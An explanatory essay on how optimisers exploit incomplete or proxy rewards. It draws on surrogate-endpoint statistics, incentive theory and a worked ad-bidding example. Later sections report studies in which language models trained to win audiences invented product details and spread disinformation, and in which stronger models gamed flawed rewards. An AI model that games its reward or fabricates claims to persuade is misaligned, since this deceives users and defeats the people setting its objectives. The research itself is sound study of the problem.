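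*Information Directed Sampling for Linear Partial Monitoring* (2020) sorts a broad class of such problems by how fast the total loss grows over *n* rounds. Leaving aside problems where one action is always best, and ignoring constants and slowly growing factors, the results are:

| Can feedback reveal which action is better? | Total loss grows like | Size for a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, by trying the actions being compared or ones that connect them | √*n* | 1,000 |
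| Yes, but sometimes only by trying other actions | *n*^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Not for every pair of actions | *n* | 1,000,000 |

The learner's average loss per round shrinks towards zero if the feedback reveals the differences, even indirectly. Otherwise, the learner can keep losing the same amount per round forever.

This applies to cleverer optimisers too, since the calculation for the two ads covered every possible rule. But it assumed that both ads leave exactly the same data, which they rarely do. People annoyed by the intrusive ad might, for instance, spend slightly less time on the firm's site. If such clues let a rule change its probability of choosing the plain ad by at most δ between the two cases, the two expected losses add up to at least (1 − δ) × *d*. The larger loss is therefore at least half of that.

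This formula distinguishes value obscured by noise from value that never reaches the data. If the data differ at all between the two cases, enough independent observations push δ towards 1 and the guaranteed loss towards zero. The 7 cents in the retail example are in the data, and 36 million people would be enough to detect them. A more capable optimiser can help here by making better use of weak evidence. If the data don't differ, δ stays at zero however many people see the ads.

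In many real cases, the data are incomplete but still narrow the range of possible values. *Privacy-Robust Incrementality Measurement for Advertising Systems under Signal Loss* (Shekhar and Howard, 2026) calculates this range for experiments with missing sales. Suppose a firm records purchases by 1% of the people who could see an ad and 0.8% of the control group, and knows only that each figure captures between 60% and 80% of actual purchases. The true rates are then between 1.25% and 1.67% with the ad, and between 1% and 1.33% without it. The ad's effect could therefore be anywhere from a decrease of 0.08 percentage points to an increase of 0.67.

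More participants won't narrow this range. If the firm's decision depends on whether the effect exceeds some threshold within the range, the firm can't decide reliably using any method that relies on the same report. Shekhar and Howard simulated such losses on data from two real experiments, one with two million records. The original data showed a positive effect in both, but once the simulation included sampling error and reporting noise, they couldn't confirm it under any of the conditions they tried.

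If the firm knew that the same share of purchases goes missing in both groups, it could narrow the effect to between 0.25 and 0.33 percentage points. Random assignment makes this plausible, because similar numbers of people refuse tracking in the two groups. But the shares could differ if the ad changes how people buy, for instance by prompting them to order by phone.

The other remedy is to collect a new kind of observation, like the shop records that Lewis and Reiley matched to ads. Everitt and colleagues recommend giving an agent information about a state from outside that state. If a robot can learn about the shower only by standing in it, the robot has to rely on a sensor that the shower breaks. A supervisor in another room could tell it that the shower is worthless.

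The software firm could survey people who saw each ad. Without the survey, every rule risks an expected loss of at least $500, so a survey that would settle which ad is better is a bargain if it costs less than that. It is a better bargain if the firm has to make the same choice every month.

Without a survey, the owners can still use what they know about people. If they are 90% sure that the intrusive ad is worse, choosing the plain ad has an expected loss of $100. Such general knowledge has limits. Everitt and colleagues show that even an agent that knows most of its rewards are correct, and tries to allow for the rest, can suffer close to the maximum loss.

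A more capable optimiser might also predict that people dislike ads that cover the page. But if it maximises the stated reward, this prediction wouldn't affect its choice, because both ads still score the same. The owners have to lower the value of conversions from the intrusive ad or forbid it, and if they misjudge the ad, they won't be able to tell from the system's data.

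## Short-term measures standing in for long-term value

Some value is missing from the bidding system's data only because it hasn't arrived yet. A charity that signs up today may use the software for ten years or abandon it within a week. The software firm must set its bids before it finds out, so it judges an ad or discount by something it can measure sooner. A *surrogate* is a proxy that someone observes early and uses to estimate an action's effect on a later outcome.

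Much of the theory comes from medicine, where researchers running a trial can measure the size of a tumour long before they can count deaths. They call the action being tested the *treatment*, a term that can also apply to an ad or a discount.

### When an early measure is enough

Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, trace the formal study of surrogates to the statistician Ross Prentice. In 1989 he proposed that a test for an effect on the surrogate should also be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. Let W record whether a person got the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the later outcome. Prentice's main condition is then

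> P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

If the surrogate S is known, learning whether the person got the treatment doesn't improve the prediction of the outcome Y. All of the treatment's effect on Y must show up in S. S must also help to predict Y.

For the software firm, S might be whether a visitor downloads the guide, and Y whether they later buy a plan. If the firm compares two ads, the condition requires the purchase rate among downloaders to be the same for both ads, and likewise among people who didn't download.

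The condition fails if the treatment affects the outcome other than through the short-term measure. An ad might bring in no extra downloads but make people remember the firm's name and later buy a plan. The condition also fails if something unrecorded affects both the short-term measure and the outcome. People who need invoicing software, for example, are more likely both to download the guide and to buy a plan. A prize draw for downloaders would attract people without that need, like the students who wanted the guide for coursework, and they are less likely to buy.

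A surrogate can therefore work for one treatment and fail for another, as *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* points out. The link between S and Y must also stay stable. If 5% of downloaders bought a plan last year, but a competitor has since started giving away similar software, the 5% rate is no longer a good guide to how many downloaders will buy.

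### The surrogate paradox

Suppose 10% of visitors to the firm's website sign up for an account, and each sign-up is worth $25 in later sales. A discount raises the share to 15%. It also teaches customers to wait for the next discount, which costs the firm $3 per visitor. The overall effect is

> 5% × $25 − $3 = −$1.75 per visitor

A firm can increase sign-ups by half and end up worse off. Chen, Geng and Jia named this the surrogate paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points* (2007). A treatment improves the surrogate (here, sign-ups), and the surrogate improves the outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. They show that this can happen even when the surrogate meets several of the formal criteria that statisticians had proposed.

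A surrogate can rise while long-term value falls if the firm looks only at the surrogate's average. Suppose the surrogate is the time a customer spends using the software each day, and customers who spend 0, 10 and 30 minutes are worth $0, $10 and $12. At first everyone spends 10 minutes. A redesign then drives half of the customers away and gets the other half to spend 30 minutes. Average use rises from 10 to 15 minutes, but average value falls from $10 to $6. Prentice's condition still holds, because the minutes determine the value in the same way with or without the redesign. The firm can avoid this mistake by averaging each customer's predicted value instead of their minutes.

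That wouldn't help with the discount, whose harm never shows up in sign-ups. How misleading sign-ups are depends on how that harm varies. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* explains that a drug's effect on a surrogate can still predict its effect on survival if its side effects are unrelated to its benefits, but may not if the side effects grow in proportion to the benefits. If every discount costs the firm $3 per visitor, whatever its size, ranking the discounts by sign-ups still gives the right order. But if the harm grows with the number of sign-ups, so that each extra percentage point of sign-ups brings in 25 cents and costs 60 cents, the discount with the most sign-ups is the worst.

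The best-known real case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats, but according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), nobody knew whether such treatment reduced the risk of death.

CAST randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo after checking that the drugs suppressed their extra beats, so the surrogate had already improved. Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives the result after an average of ten months:

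| | Patients | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide | 755 | 63 | 8.3% |
| Placebo | 743 | 26 | 3.5% |

The researchers stopped this part of the trial early because of the deaths. Two-thirds of all the deaths came from heart rhythm disturbances, which the drugs were supposed to prevent.

Drug companies already had data on more than 3,000 patients who had taken these drugs, but *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990) reports that those data showed no sign of the danger. Some heart patients die whatever treatment they get, so the extra deaths were presumably hard to notice without a placebo group.

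### Combining several early measures

One early measure rarely captures everything a treatment does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several, using two sets of data. An experiment shows who got the treatment and how their early outcomes turned out, but not the final outcome. Older records show early and final outcomes, but not who got the treatment. The method has three steps:

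1. Use the older records to fit a model that predicts the final outcome from the early ones.
2. Apply the model to each person in the experiment. The prediction is that person's *surrogate index*.
3. Subtract the control group's average index from the treatment group's.

In the simplest case, this means multiplying the effect on each early measure by a weight and adding up the results. If the weights from the records are $5 for a download and $200 for a customer's first invoice, an ad that raises downloads by four percentage points and first invoices by one is worth 4% × $5 + 1% × $200 = $2.20 per person.

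The method relies on three assumptions. The first is that treatment is random, or as good as random among people with the same recorded characteristics. The second is that Prentice's condition holds for the early measures taken together. The third, which Athey and colleagues call comparability, is that people with the same early measures and characteristics have the same expected final outcome in both sets of data. The older records must also include people whose early measures resemble those of people in the experiment.

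Using several measures makes Prentice's condition more plausible. If a firm learns from informative ads that clicks often lead to purchases, it will overrate a clickbait ad that attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product. Also measuring how long visitors stay on the website would reduce the error, because people who clicked by mistake soon leave.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside, 4,405 people were eligible for the programme's services and 1,040 in a control group were not. Over nine years, the programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues tried to recover this figure from the early results in Riverside and the records of 13,725 people in three other places. They compared the index with a simple alternative, which assumes that the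 average effect so far will last:

| Quarters of early data | Average effect on employment so far | Surrogate index estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

With six quarters of data, the index produced an estimate close to the nine-year result, while the simple method's estimate was nearly twice that result. The programme's effect was large at first and then faded. The index could account for this because it used data from the other places on how well early employment predicts later employment. It estimated the effect on quarterly earnings at $239, close to the actual effect of $249.

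Athey and colleagues had the full nine years of data, so they could also test the assumptions. Prentice's condition clearly failed with one quarter of data, but with six quarters they found no significant sign of failure for either employment or earnings. Comparability failed too. People in Riverside worked slightly less over the nine years than similar people elsewhere, and the gap was too large to be chance. This probably did little harm to the estimate, because a gap that affects both groups in Riverside equally cancels out when the method compares them.

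A firm that needs the method can't run these tests, because none of its data show both the treatment and the final outcome. It can still ask how large the error might be. If the outcome could be any number and nothing limits how badly an assumption fails, the data can't rule out any effect. Employment rates have a limited range, so the bounds for GAIN are finite but wide. With six quarters of data and without assuming Prentice's condition, the effect could be anything from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4. Without comparability, the range runs from a fall of 7.6 points to a rise of 19.4.

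The range is narrower if the firm knows a limit on the size of the effect that bypasses the surrogate. If that effect is at most $3 per visitor in either direction, the discount's apparent gain of $1.25 per visitor could be anything from a loss of $1.75 to a gain of $4.25. To be sure of any gain, the firm would need sign-ups to rise by more than 12 percentage points, not 5. The $3 limit has to come from what the firm knows about its customers, since it isn't in the data.

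Athey and colleagues suggest that researchers build a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. If an index based on six quarters of data correctly predicted the long-term effects of many job programmes, people would have more reason to trust it for the next one.

### Learning from past experiments

*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* calls Prentice's criteria "conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice". Many medical statisticians instead compare trials to see whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the final outcome. Large technology companies are well placed to do the same because they run many experiments. Netflix, for example, runs thousands a year, each comparing versions of its service on randomly chosen users.

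Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, rate a proxy by how closely its measured effect tracks the true long-term effect. The rating is a correlation:

> quality = correlation of true effects / √(1 + noise / signal)

The numerator is the correlation between a treatment's true effects on the proxy and on the long-term outcome. Signal is the variance of the true effects on the proxy across experiments, and noise is the variance of the error in measuring the effect on the proxy within one experiment.

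Suppose proxy A has a correlation of 0.9, but its noise is eight times its signal. Its quality is 0.9/√(1 + 8) = 0.3. Proxy B has a correlation of 0.6 and noise 1.25 times its signal, so its quality is 0.6/√(1 + 1.25) = 0.4, which makes it the better choice. With a hundred times as many people in the experiment, the noise falls to a hundredth, and A's quality rises to 0.87 while B's rises to 0.60. The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the experiment.

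Tripuraneni and colleagues used 307 experiments on a recommendation system to build a weighted combination of three proxies. On experiments they hadn't used to set the weights, the combination's estimated quality, measured as a correlation, was 0.30, compared with 0.28 for an earlier method and 0.26 for the best single proxy. A correlation of 0.30 is still weak.

The correlation between treatments' true effects on short-term and long-term measures is hard to estimate because experiments measure those effects with noise. In *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024) explain how this noise can mislead. People who use Netflix a lot are also more likely to keep their subscriptions. If chance puts more of these people in the treatment group, the treatment seems to improve both use and subscriptions. Over many experiments, these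 chance imbalances make the two effects look related even if no treatment changed use or subscriptions.

In 96 comparisons at Netflix, the apparent link between a short-term and a long-term measure was about 50% stronger with samples of one million users than with 15 million. Bibaut and colleagues estimate how much of the link comes from chance differences between groups and subtract that part. This removed about 63% of the error in the typical case. But if a treatment also affects the long-term outcome directly, the resulting proxy captures at best the part of the effect that passes through the short-term measures.

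Netflix then checked whether a better proxy would have led to better decisions. In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) looked back at 123 experiments and estimated how much the company would have gained on its long-term measure under different rules for deciding what to launch. The winning version in an experiment has often won partly by luck, so its measured gain is usually too high. To avoid this, they split each experiment's users, choosing the winner with one part of the data and measuring its gain with the rest. They estimated that a rule using a new proxy would have increased the total gain by about 33%. The evidence was suggestive, with a p-value between 0.07 and 0.09, and Netflix adopted the rule.

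Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that the true effects of the next experiment come from the same distribution as those of past experiments. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) also treats experiments as independent draws from one distribution. This assumption is reasonable for a company that keeps making small changes to the same product, but Tripuraneni and colleagues warn that their method may not suit settings that change a lot.

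### Choosing whom to treat

A surrogate can correctly indicate whether a treatment helps on average and still be a poor guide to who should receive it. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Surrogates in Individual Treatment Regimes*, give an example in which the treatment improves both the surrogate and the outcome for everyone, but people who gain more on the surrogate gain less on the outcome.

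Suppose the software firm can phone only half of its new users. Let X measure how inexperienced a user is, evenly spread from 0 to 1. A call adds 3 + 2X minutes of daily use, which rises with X because beginners have more to learn, and $(3 − 2X) of later value, which falls with X because beginners are less likely to stay. If the firm phones the users whose daily use will rise most, it picks everyone with X above 0.5 and gains an average of $1.50 per call. Phoning the other half would gain an average of $2.50 per call, and choosing at random would gain $2.

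Xu and colleagues propose three measures of this kind of performance. *Surrogate regret* is the loss compared with the best possible choice, *surrogate gain* is the benefit compared with treating nobody, and *surrogate efficiency* is the benefit compared with choosing at random. Averaged over all users, including those who get no call, the regret here is 50 cents, the gain is 75 cents and the efficiency is minus 25 cents.

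Real advertising data gave a much better result. Xu and colleagues analysed experiments from the advertising company Criteo, covering about 25 million users, in which some randomly chosen people got no ads. They used visits to the advertiser's website as a surrogate for purchases. When the budget covered ads for a tenth of the users, choosing people by the expected effect on visits produced about 63 extra purchases per 100,000 users with one of their four prediction methods. Choosing by the expected effect on purchases produced 74, and choosing at random produced 9. Choosing by the surrogate beat random choice with all four methods and at every budget they tried.

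This supports the earlier finding that site visits are a useful proxy for purchases. But Xu and colleagues split one dataset at random into training and test data, so they tested the rules only on the kinds of people and ads used to train them.

### Searching for a high score

When a firm uses a surrogate to estimate an action's effect, someone has proposed that action, often for reasons unrelated to the surrogate's weaknesses. An optimiser instead searches for the action with the highest estimate, so it tends to find actions whose estimates are too high, as with lead scores.

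Suppose the software firm has 1,000 possible offers. For 990 of them, the surrogate gives the correct effect, which is a gain of at most $1 per visitor. The other 10 are discounts, which score $1.25 but actually lose $1.75. The surrogate is right 99% of the time for an offer picked at random, but an optimiser that picks the highest score always chooses a discount.

Past experiments may not reveal the problem. If the firm checks the surrogate on 50 randomly chosen offers, it has about a 60% chance of testing no discounts. Adding users to each experiment wouldn't help, because the firm would only measure the same offers more accurately.

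An optimiser also breaks the assumption that new actions resemble past ones. The model that predicted incrementality at Meta lost accuracy on unfamiliar campaigns, even though nobody had chosen those campaigns to mislead it. A system that searches for high scores can find actions for which the old link between sign-ups and sales no longer holds. Product teams may do the same by designing changes to move the proxy once they know it decides what gets launched. Athey and colleagues compare this to "teaching to the test", where a school raises its pupils' scores without improving their later lives.

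The danger is smaller if the optimiser can choose only among familiar actions, such as bids for ads the firm has already tested. In the example, a system that can't offer discounts gets every estimate right, but it also can't find an unfamiliar offer better than any the firm has tried.

### Checking the surrogate later

The usual response is to keep checking the surrogate against the long-term outcome. Weir and Taylor recommend that regulators use conditional approval more often, letting a drug reach patients based on a surrogate while further trials measure its effect on outcomes that matter to them. The software firm could similarly withhold the optimiser's changes from a random group of visitors and later compare sales between the two groups.

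A firm with 20,000 visitors a month could offer the discount to half of them for one month, then track later sales for a year. If one sign-up in twenty normally leads to a $500 plan, the sample-size formula from the previous section requires about 6,400 people in each group to detect a loss of $1.75 per visitor. The firm has 10,000 in each, so the experiment is large enough, but the result takes a year to arrive.

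If the firm gives everyone the discount during that year, it serves 240,000 visitors and loses $420,000. If it withholds the discount, and sign-ups were in fact a reliable guide, it misses a gain of $300,000. With only these two possibilities, waiting is better on average if the chance that the discount is harmful exceeds

> 1.25 / (1.25 + 1.75) = about 42%

This calculation makes waiting look worthwhile only when the firm has serious doubts. Much smaller doubts would be enough if the possible harm were larger or hard to reverse, as with the heart drugs.

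Repeated checks also work less well when the optimiser changes its behaviour faster than the outcomes arrive. If the system moves to a new kind of offer every month, a result that takes a year to arrive is about an offer it stopped using months ago. The firm can use that result to correct the surrogate for similar offers, but the current offer still has no long-term record. To learn the current offer's long-term effect, the firm has to make the system change offers less often or keep some visitors on the same offer for a year.

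## What happens to the things the reward leaves out

The owners of the software firm find it hard to say how much a charity's use of the free edition is worth to them, so they might set *c*, the value of a charity's sign-up, to zero and hope that charities still find the software. The harm from doing this depends on whether sales and charity sign-ups compete for something scarce, such as the advertising budget, and on how much the firm could lose.

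### Paying for half of a job

A school that wants to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores faces a similar problem. Tests capture basic skills fairly well but miss curiosity and creative thinking, and teachers have limited time. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, work out how large a bonus to offer when an agent divides effort between a measurable task and an unmeasurable one.

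In their model, the agent gets a fixed wage plus a bonus α for each unit of measured output. Let B₁ be the value to the principal of one more unit of effort on the measured task, and B₂ the value of one more unit on the unmeasured task. Let *k* be the amount of unmeasured effort that the agent drops for each extra unit of measured effort. If the agent doesn't mind risk, the best bonus is

> α = B₁ − *k* × B₂

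Suppose an extra hour of teaching is worth $10 to the school, whether it goes to test skills or to anything else. If an extra hour on test skills takes no time from other teaching, the best bonus is $10 an hour. If it takes half an hour, the best bonus falls to $5, and if it takes a full hour, the school should pay no bonus. If work on test skills instead makes the other teaching easier, so that teachers do half an hour more of it, the best bonus rises to $15. When test scores are noisy, teachers who dislike risk should get smaller bonuses than these.

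The formula assumes that teachers do some of the unmeasured work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this is realistic, because people may enjoy their work up to a point.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a job for which the best bonus is zero. A homeowner hires a contractor and can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the contractor's attention to detail. The contractor cares only about the total hours worked, not how they are divided, and will happily work some hours for a fixed fee. The job is worthless if nobody attends to detail. Any bonus for speed would lead the contractor to put all the effort into speed, which ruins the job, while a contractor on a fixed fee will divide the hours as the homeowner asks. They suggest that this is why home renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time.

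Fast-food chains fit the model too. A franchisee keeps at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales, while the manager of a company-owned restaurant usually gets no bonus for sales or profit. A manager with a large sales bonus might let the restaurant run down, but a franchisee has a reason to protect its long-term value because they own it.

A fixed wage has no good equivalent for a bidding system. Without a bonus for speed, a contractor has time for the details, but weakening a bidding system's incentive to sell doesn't make it direct more ads to charities. The firm can weaken that incentive by raising the target T, but this lowers every bid, so the firm spends less and fewer charities see the ads by accident.

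Another of Holmstrom and Milgrom's results carries over better. They find that a principal with two agents should give the tasks easiest to measure to one and the rest to the other. The software firm could likewise run a separate campaign for charities, with its own budget that the sales campaign couldn't spend. The firm would still have to choose a reward for the charity campaign.

### A shared limit

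Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply similar reasoning to an optimiser that has no interests of its own. In their model, a state of the world is a list of *attributes*, the things the principal cares about. For a site that recommends articles or videos, these might be advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The principal always prefers more of each attribute, but increasing any of them uses more of a limited shared resource, such as users' attention. Each attribute also has a floor below which it can't fall.

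The proxy rewards some attributes and ignores the rest. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every ignored attribute is at its lowest possible value. If one were above that value, the optimiser could lower it slightly, use the freed resource to raise a rewarded attribute, and score higher.

An example with two attributes shows what happens on the way there. Let *a* be the firm's sales and *b* its work for charities, scaled so that the owners' utility is *a* + *b*. The shared limit is *a*² + *b*² ≤ 100, neither can fall below zero, and the firm starts at (5, 5). The optimiser gets a reward only for *a*.

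| Stage | *a* | *b* | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| No spare resource left | 8.66 | 5 | 13.66 |
| Later | 9.5 | 3.12 | 12.62 |
| Later still | 9.9 | 1.41 | 11.31 |
| End | 10 | 0 | 10 |

At the start, the firm uses only 50 of the 100 units available. If the optimiser uses up the other 50 first, sales rise while charity work stays the same, and utility goes from 10 to 13.66. That is close to the maximum of 14.14, which is reached when both attributes are 7.07. From then on, the optimiser can raise sales (*a*) only by lowering charity work (*b*), and each extra unit of sales takes away more charity work than the last. The loss is about 1.7 units of charity work per unit of sales at first, and 7 by the time *a* reaches 9.9.

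The owners end up exactly as well off as they were at the start. The argument's fifth premise, that stronger optimisation makes the gap more harmful, therefore holds here only once the spare resource has run out. An owner who tried the system for a month and saw the early gains would have no warning of the later losses.

### How far a neglected attribute can fall

In this example, the owners' loss is limited because *b* can't fall below zero. If that floor alone were removed, the optimiser would still stop at (10, 0). The resource limit uses the square of *b*, and −3 squared is 9, so pushing *b* below zero would use up resource instead of freeing it.

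The loss can become much larger if the optimiser keeps gaining as *b* falls. Suppose *b* is now the firm's goodwill, which can go below zero when people avoid the firm, and each unit below zero frees one unit of resource. The limit for negative *b* is *a*² + *b* ≤ 100. If the floor on *b* is −44, the optimiser raises *a* to 12 and utility falls to −32. If the floor is −300, *a* reaches 20 and utility falls to −280. We can make utility as low as we like by lowering the floor far enough.

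Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the condition under which this happens. For any level of utility *u*, however low, consider the set of possible states worth at least *u*. Suppose this set is *compact* for every *u*, which here means that it includes its boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity. Then, for every *u* and every proxy that omits an attribute, there is a floor low enough that optimisation ends with utility at or below *u*. Conversely, if the set isn't compact for some *u*, there is no such guarantee for at least one of these proxies.

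Compactness means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. It fails if the attributes trade off at a constant rate that leaves the principal no worse off. Suppose the limit were *a* + *b* ≤ 20. The optimiser would first move from (5, 5) to (15, 5), which is worth 20. After that, each further unit of *a* would reduce *b* by exactly one unit, so even (1,000, −980) would be worth 20 to the owners. The states worth at least 20 would therefore have no bound. The theorem requires such exchanges to eventually make the principal worse off, either because the principal cares less about each further unit of the rewarded attribute or because each unit takes more resource.

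Most of what the software firm neglects can only fall to a certain floor, and that limit matters more here than the theorem. The owners' work for charities, for example, can fall to zero but no lower. Goodwill could fall further, but the firm's size limits that damage too. Unlimited loss is a more realistic worry for an optimiser that controls much more than one firm's advertising.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the principal can avoid the loss if the optimiser leaves the ignored attributes unchanged.

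### Counting everything at the wrong weight

In 2026 the philosopher Neth criticised Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model for considering only proxies that ignore some attributes, when a proxy could instead include them all in a simplified way. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that reward every attribute but may weigh them wrongly.

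An automated restaurant manager, for example, might have accurate data on the number of meals served and on customer satisfaction, and be rewarded for both. If the reward favours quantity strongly enough, the manager can still choose the cheapest ingredients and serve as many meals as possible to customers who hate them.

The general result assumes that attributes can't rise or fall without limit, and it concerns states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. If people value one of these states at η, some proxy that rewards every attribute leads to a result worth η or less as the optimiser becomes more powerful. In the software firm's example, with both floors at zero, these states form the arc from (10, 0) to (0, 10), and the ends of the arc are worth 10. A proxy that rewards both sales and charity work can therefore be as bad as one that rewards only sales.

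This proves only that such a proxy exists. Simple errors in the weights do much less damage. If the stated reward is *a* + *w* × *b*, where the correct *w* is 1, the optimiser ends up here:

| Weight *w* | *a* | *b* | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 0.5 | 8.94 | 4.47 | 13.42 |
| 0.1 | 9.95 | 1.00 | 10.95 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Giving charity work half or double its proper weight leaves the owners' utility only 5% below the best possible, so the firm has good reason to enter a rough figure for *c* instead of zero. The loss is this small because of the curved limit, under which each further unit of sales means giving up more charity work than the last. When the firm bought free-guide downloads from office managers and students, each dollar spent on an audience bought the same number of downloads, and a wrong price sent the whole budget to the students.

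Cross and colleagues also ask whether testing could rule out bad proxies. Suppose developers compare a proxy with people's true values on randomly chosen states and accept it if the two rarely differ by much. Cross and colleagues prove that, in a world that varies continuously, for any such test there is a proxy that passes and still leads a powerful optimiser to the worst possible state. They construct one by adding a narrow spike to the true values at that state. Random tests would almost never sample the spike, but an optimiser searching for the highest score would choose that state. The 10 bad discounts among the firm's 1,000 offers worked the same way.

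They describe the spiked proxy as "not particularly natural" and expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Their model doesn't cover which proxies training tends to produce, so they can't use it to say how likely a disaster is.

### Language models trained to win

A reward can also leave out truthfulness. A seller who can invent features has more ways to make a product attractive, so a system rewarded only for sales may gain by inventing them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether this happens when language models learn to win over an audience.

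El and Zou used two small open models, one from the Qwen family and one from Llama, to write sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news articles. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two versions, and another language model, playing 20 different characters, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on its winning versions. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the characters' comments. They instructed the models to stay truthful throughout.

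El and Zou then set the trained models against the originals on new material and used a stronger model, GPT-4o, to look for harmful content. Some of the results for the second training method are:

| Model and task | Contests won against the original | Harmful content | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
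| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. In another, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80.

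Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. The exception, in the table's last row, is Llama's posts, which became more popular and more accurate. Some of the increases are small. GPT-4o checked sales pitches from the original and trained versions of Llama three times each, and both versions had a rate of 2.54% in two of their checks. The reported rise of 14% therefore comes largely from one low reading for the original model. The near tripling of disinformation in Qwen's posts is much better supported, since all three checks gave similar figures.

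El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by facts such as age and income instead of by life stories. The models still learned to win, and populist rhetoric and misrepresentation still increased on average. For Llama's sales pitches, misrepresentation rose more clearly than before, from 2.4% to 3.6%. But disinformation in the election task didn't change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly, so the damage depends partly on what the audience likes.

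The gains in persuasion carried over to people, who chose the trained Llama model's product description in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. The model has no reason to avoid false claims that its audience can't check. El and Zou point out that training on real customers' reactions might do less harm, because customers can know more than the pitch tells them and penalise false claims.

### What people react to and what they say they want

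Social media companies have much more experience optimising for audience reactions. In early 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replies, retweets and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this ranking gave users what they said they wanted.

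That February, they recruited 806 American users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table shows the difference between the ranked and recent tweets in standard deviations, which measure how much answers about the recent tweets varied.

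| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets that Twitter's ranking chose, so stated preference rose along with engagement. For political tweets, engagement rose but stated preference fell. The ranked political tweets also expressed more hostility towards political opponents and made readers feel worse about those opponents. The company's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on Twitter, so anyone who judged it by that measure would have considered it a success and missed these problems.

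Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by what that person said they wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. The share of tweets attacking those opponents stayed about the same. So if exposure to other views matters, stated preference is also an incomplete proxy.

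The study covers a single point in time, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The newest tweets are also an imperfect baseline, because people may have learned to write the kind of tweets the ranking promotes. If they have, the comparison understates the ranking's effect on content.

More recent evidence suggests that the results depend heavily on which reactions a platform rewards. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 users of X (formerly Twitter) about basic values such as tradition, caring and security, then compared their answers with the values expressed in posts from accounts they followed. The posts available to a user matched that user's values moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30, but the values that X's ranking favoured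 had a correlation of −0.15 with the user's own.

Likes and reposts matched people's stated values fairly well. Replies matched them much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative, perhaps because people often reply to argue. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. As with Facebook's points for comments, this would favour posts that start arguments.

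Epstein and colleagues haven't tested this explanation directly, and their records of individual engagement come from only 149 people. In a repeat of the study, the ranking again favoured values at odds with those of Democrats, but its correlation with Republicans' values was slightly positive.

### When neglected values rise too

Some of this evidence supports a more optimistic view, that an incomplete reward may be good enough if the things people value usually rise together. Twitter's users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, and Llama's posts became more accurate as they became more popular. A firm that wants more sales will often improve its product, which is good for customers even if nobody rewards the firm for their satisfaction.

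In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed rewards for simulated tasks such as controlling traffic, managing an epidemic and playing a video game. They trained models of different sizes on these rewards to test the effect of a stronger optimiser. In five of the nine cases, larger models scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true one. In four of those five, the change was sudden.

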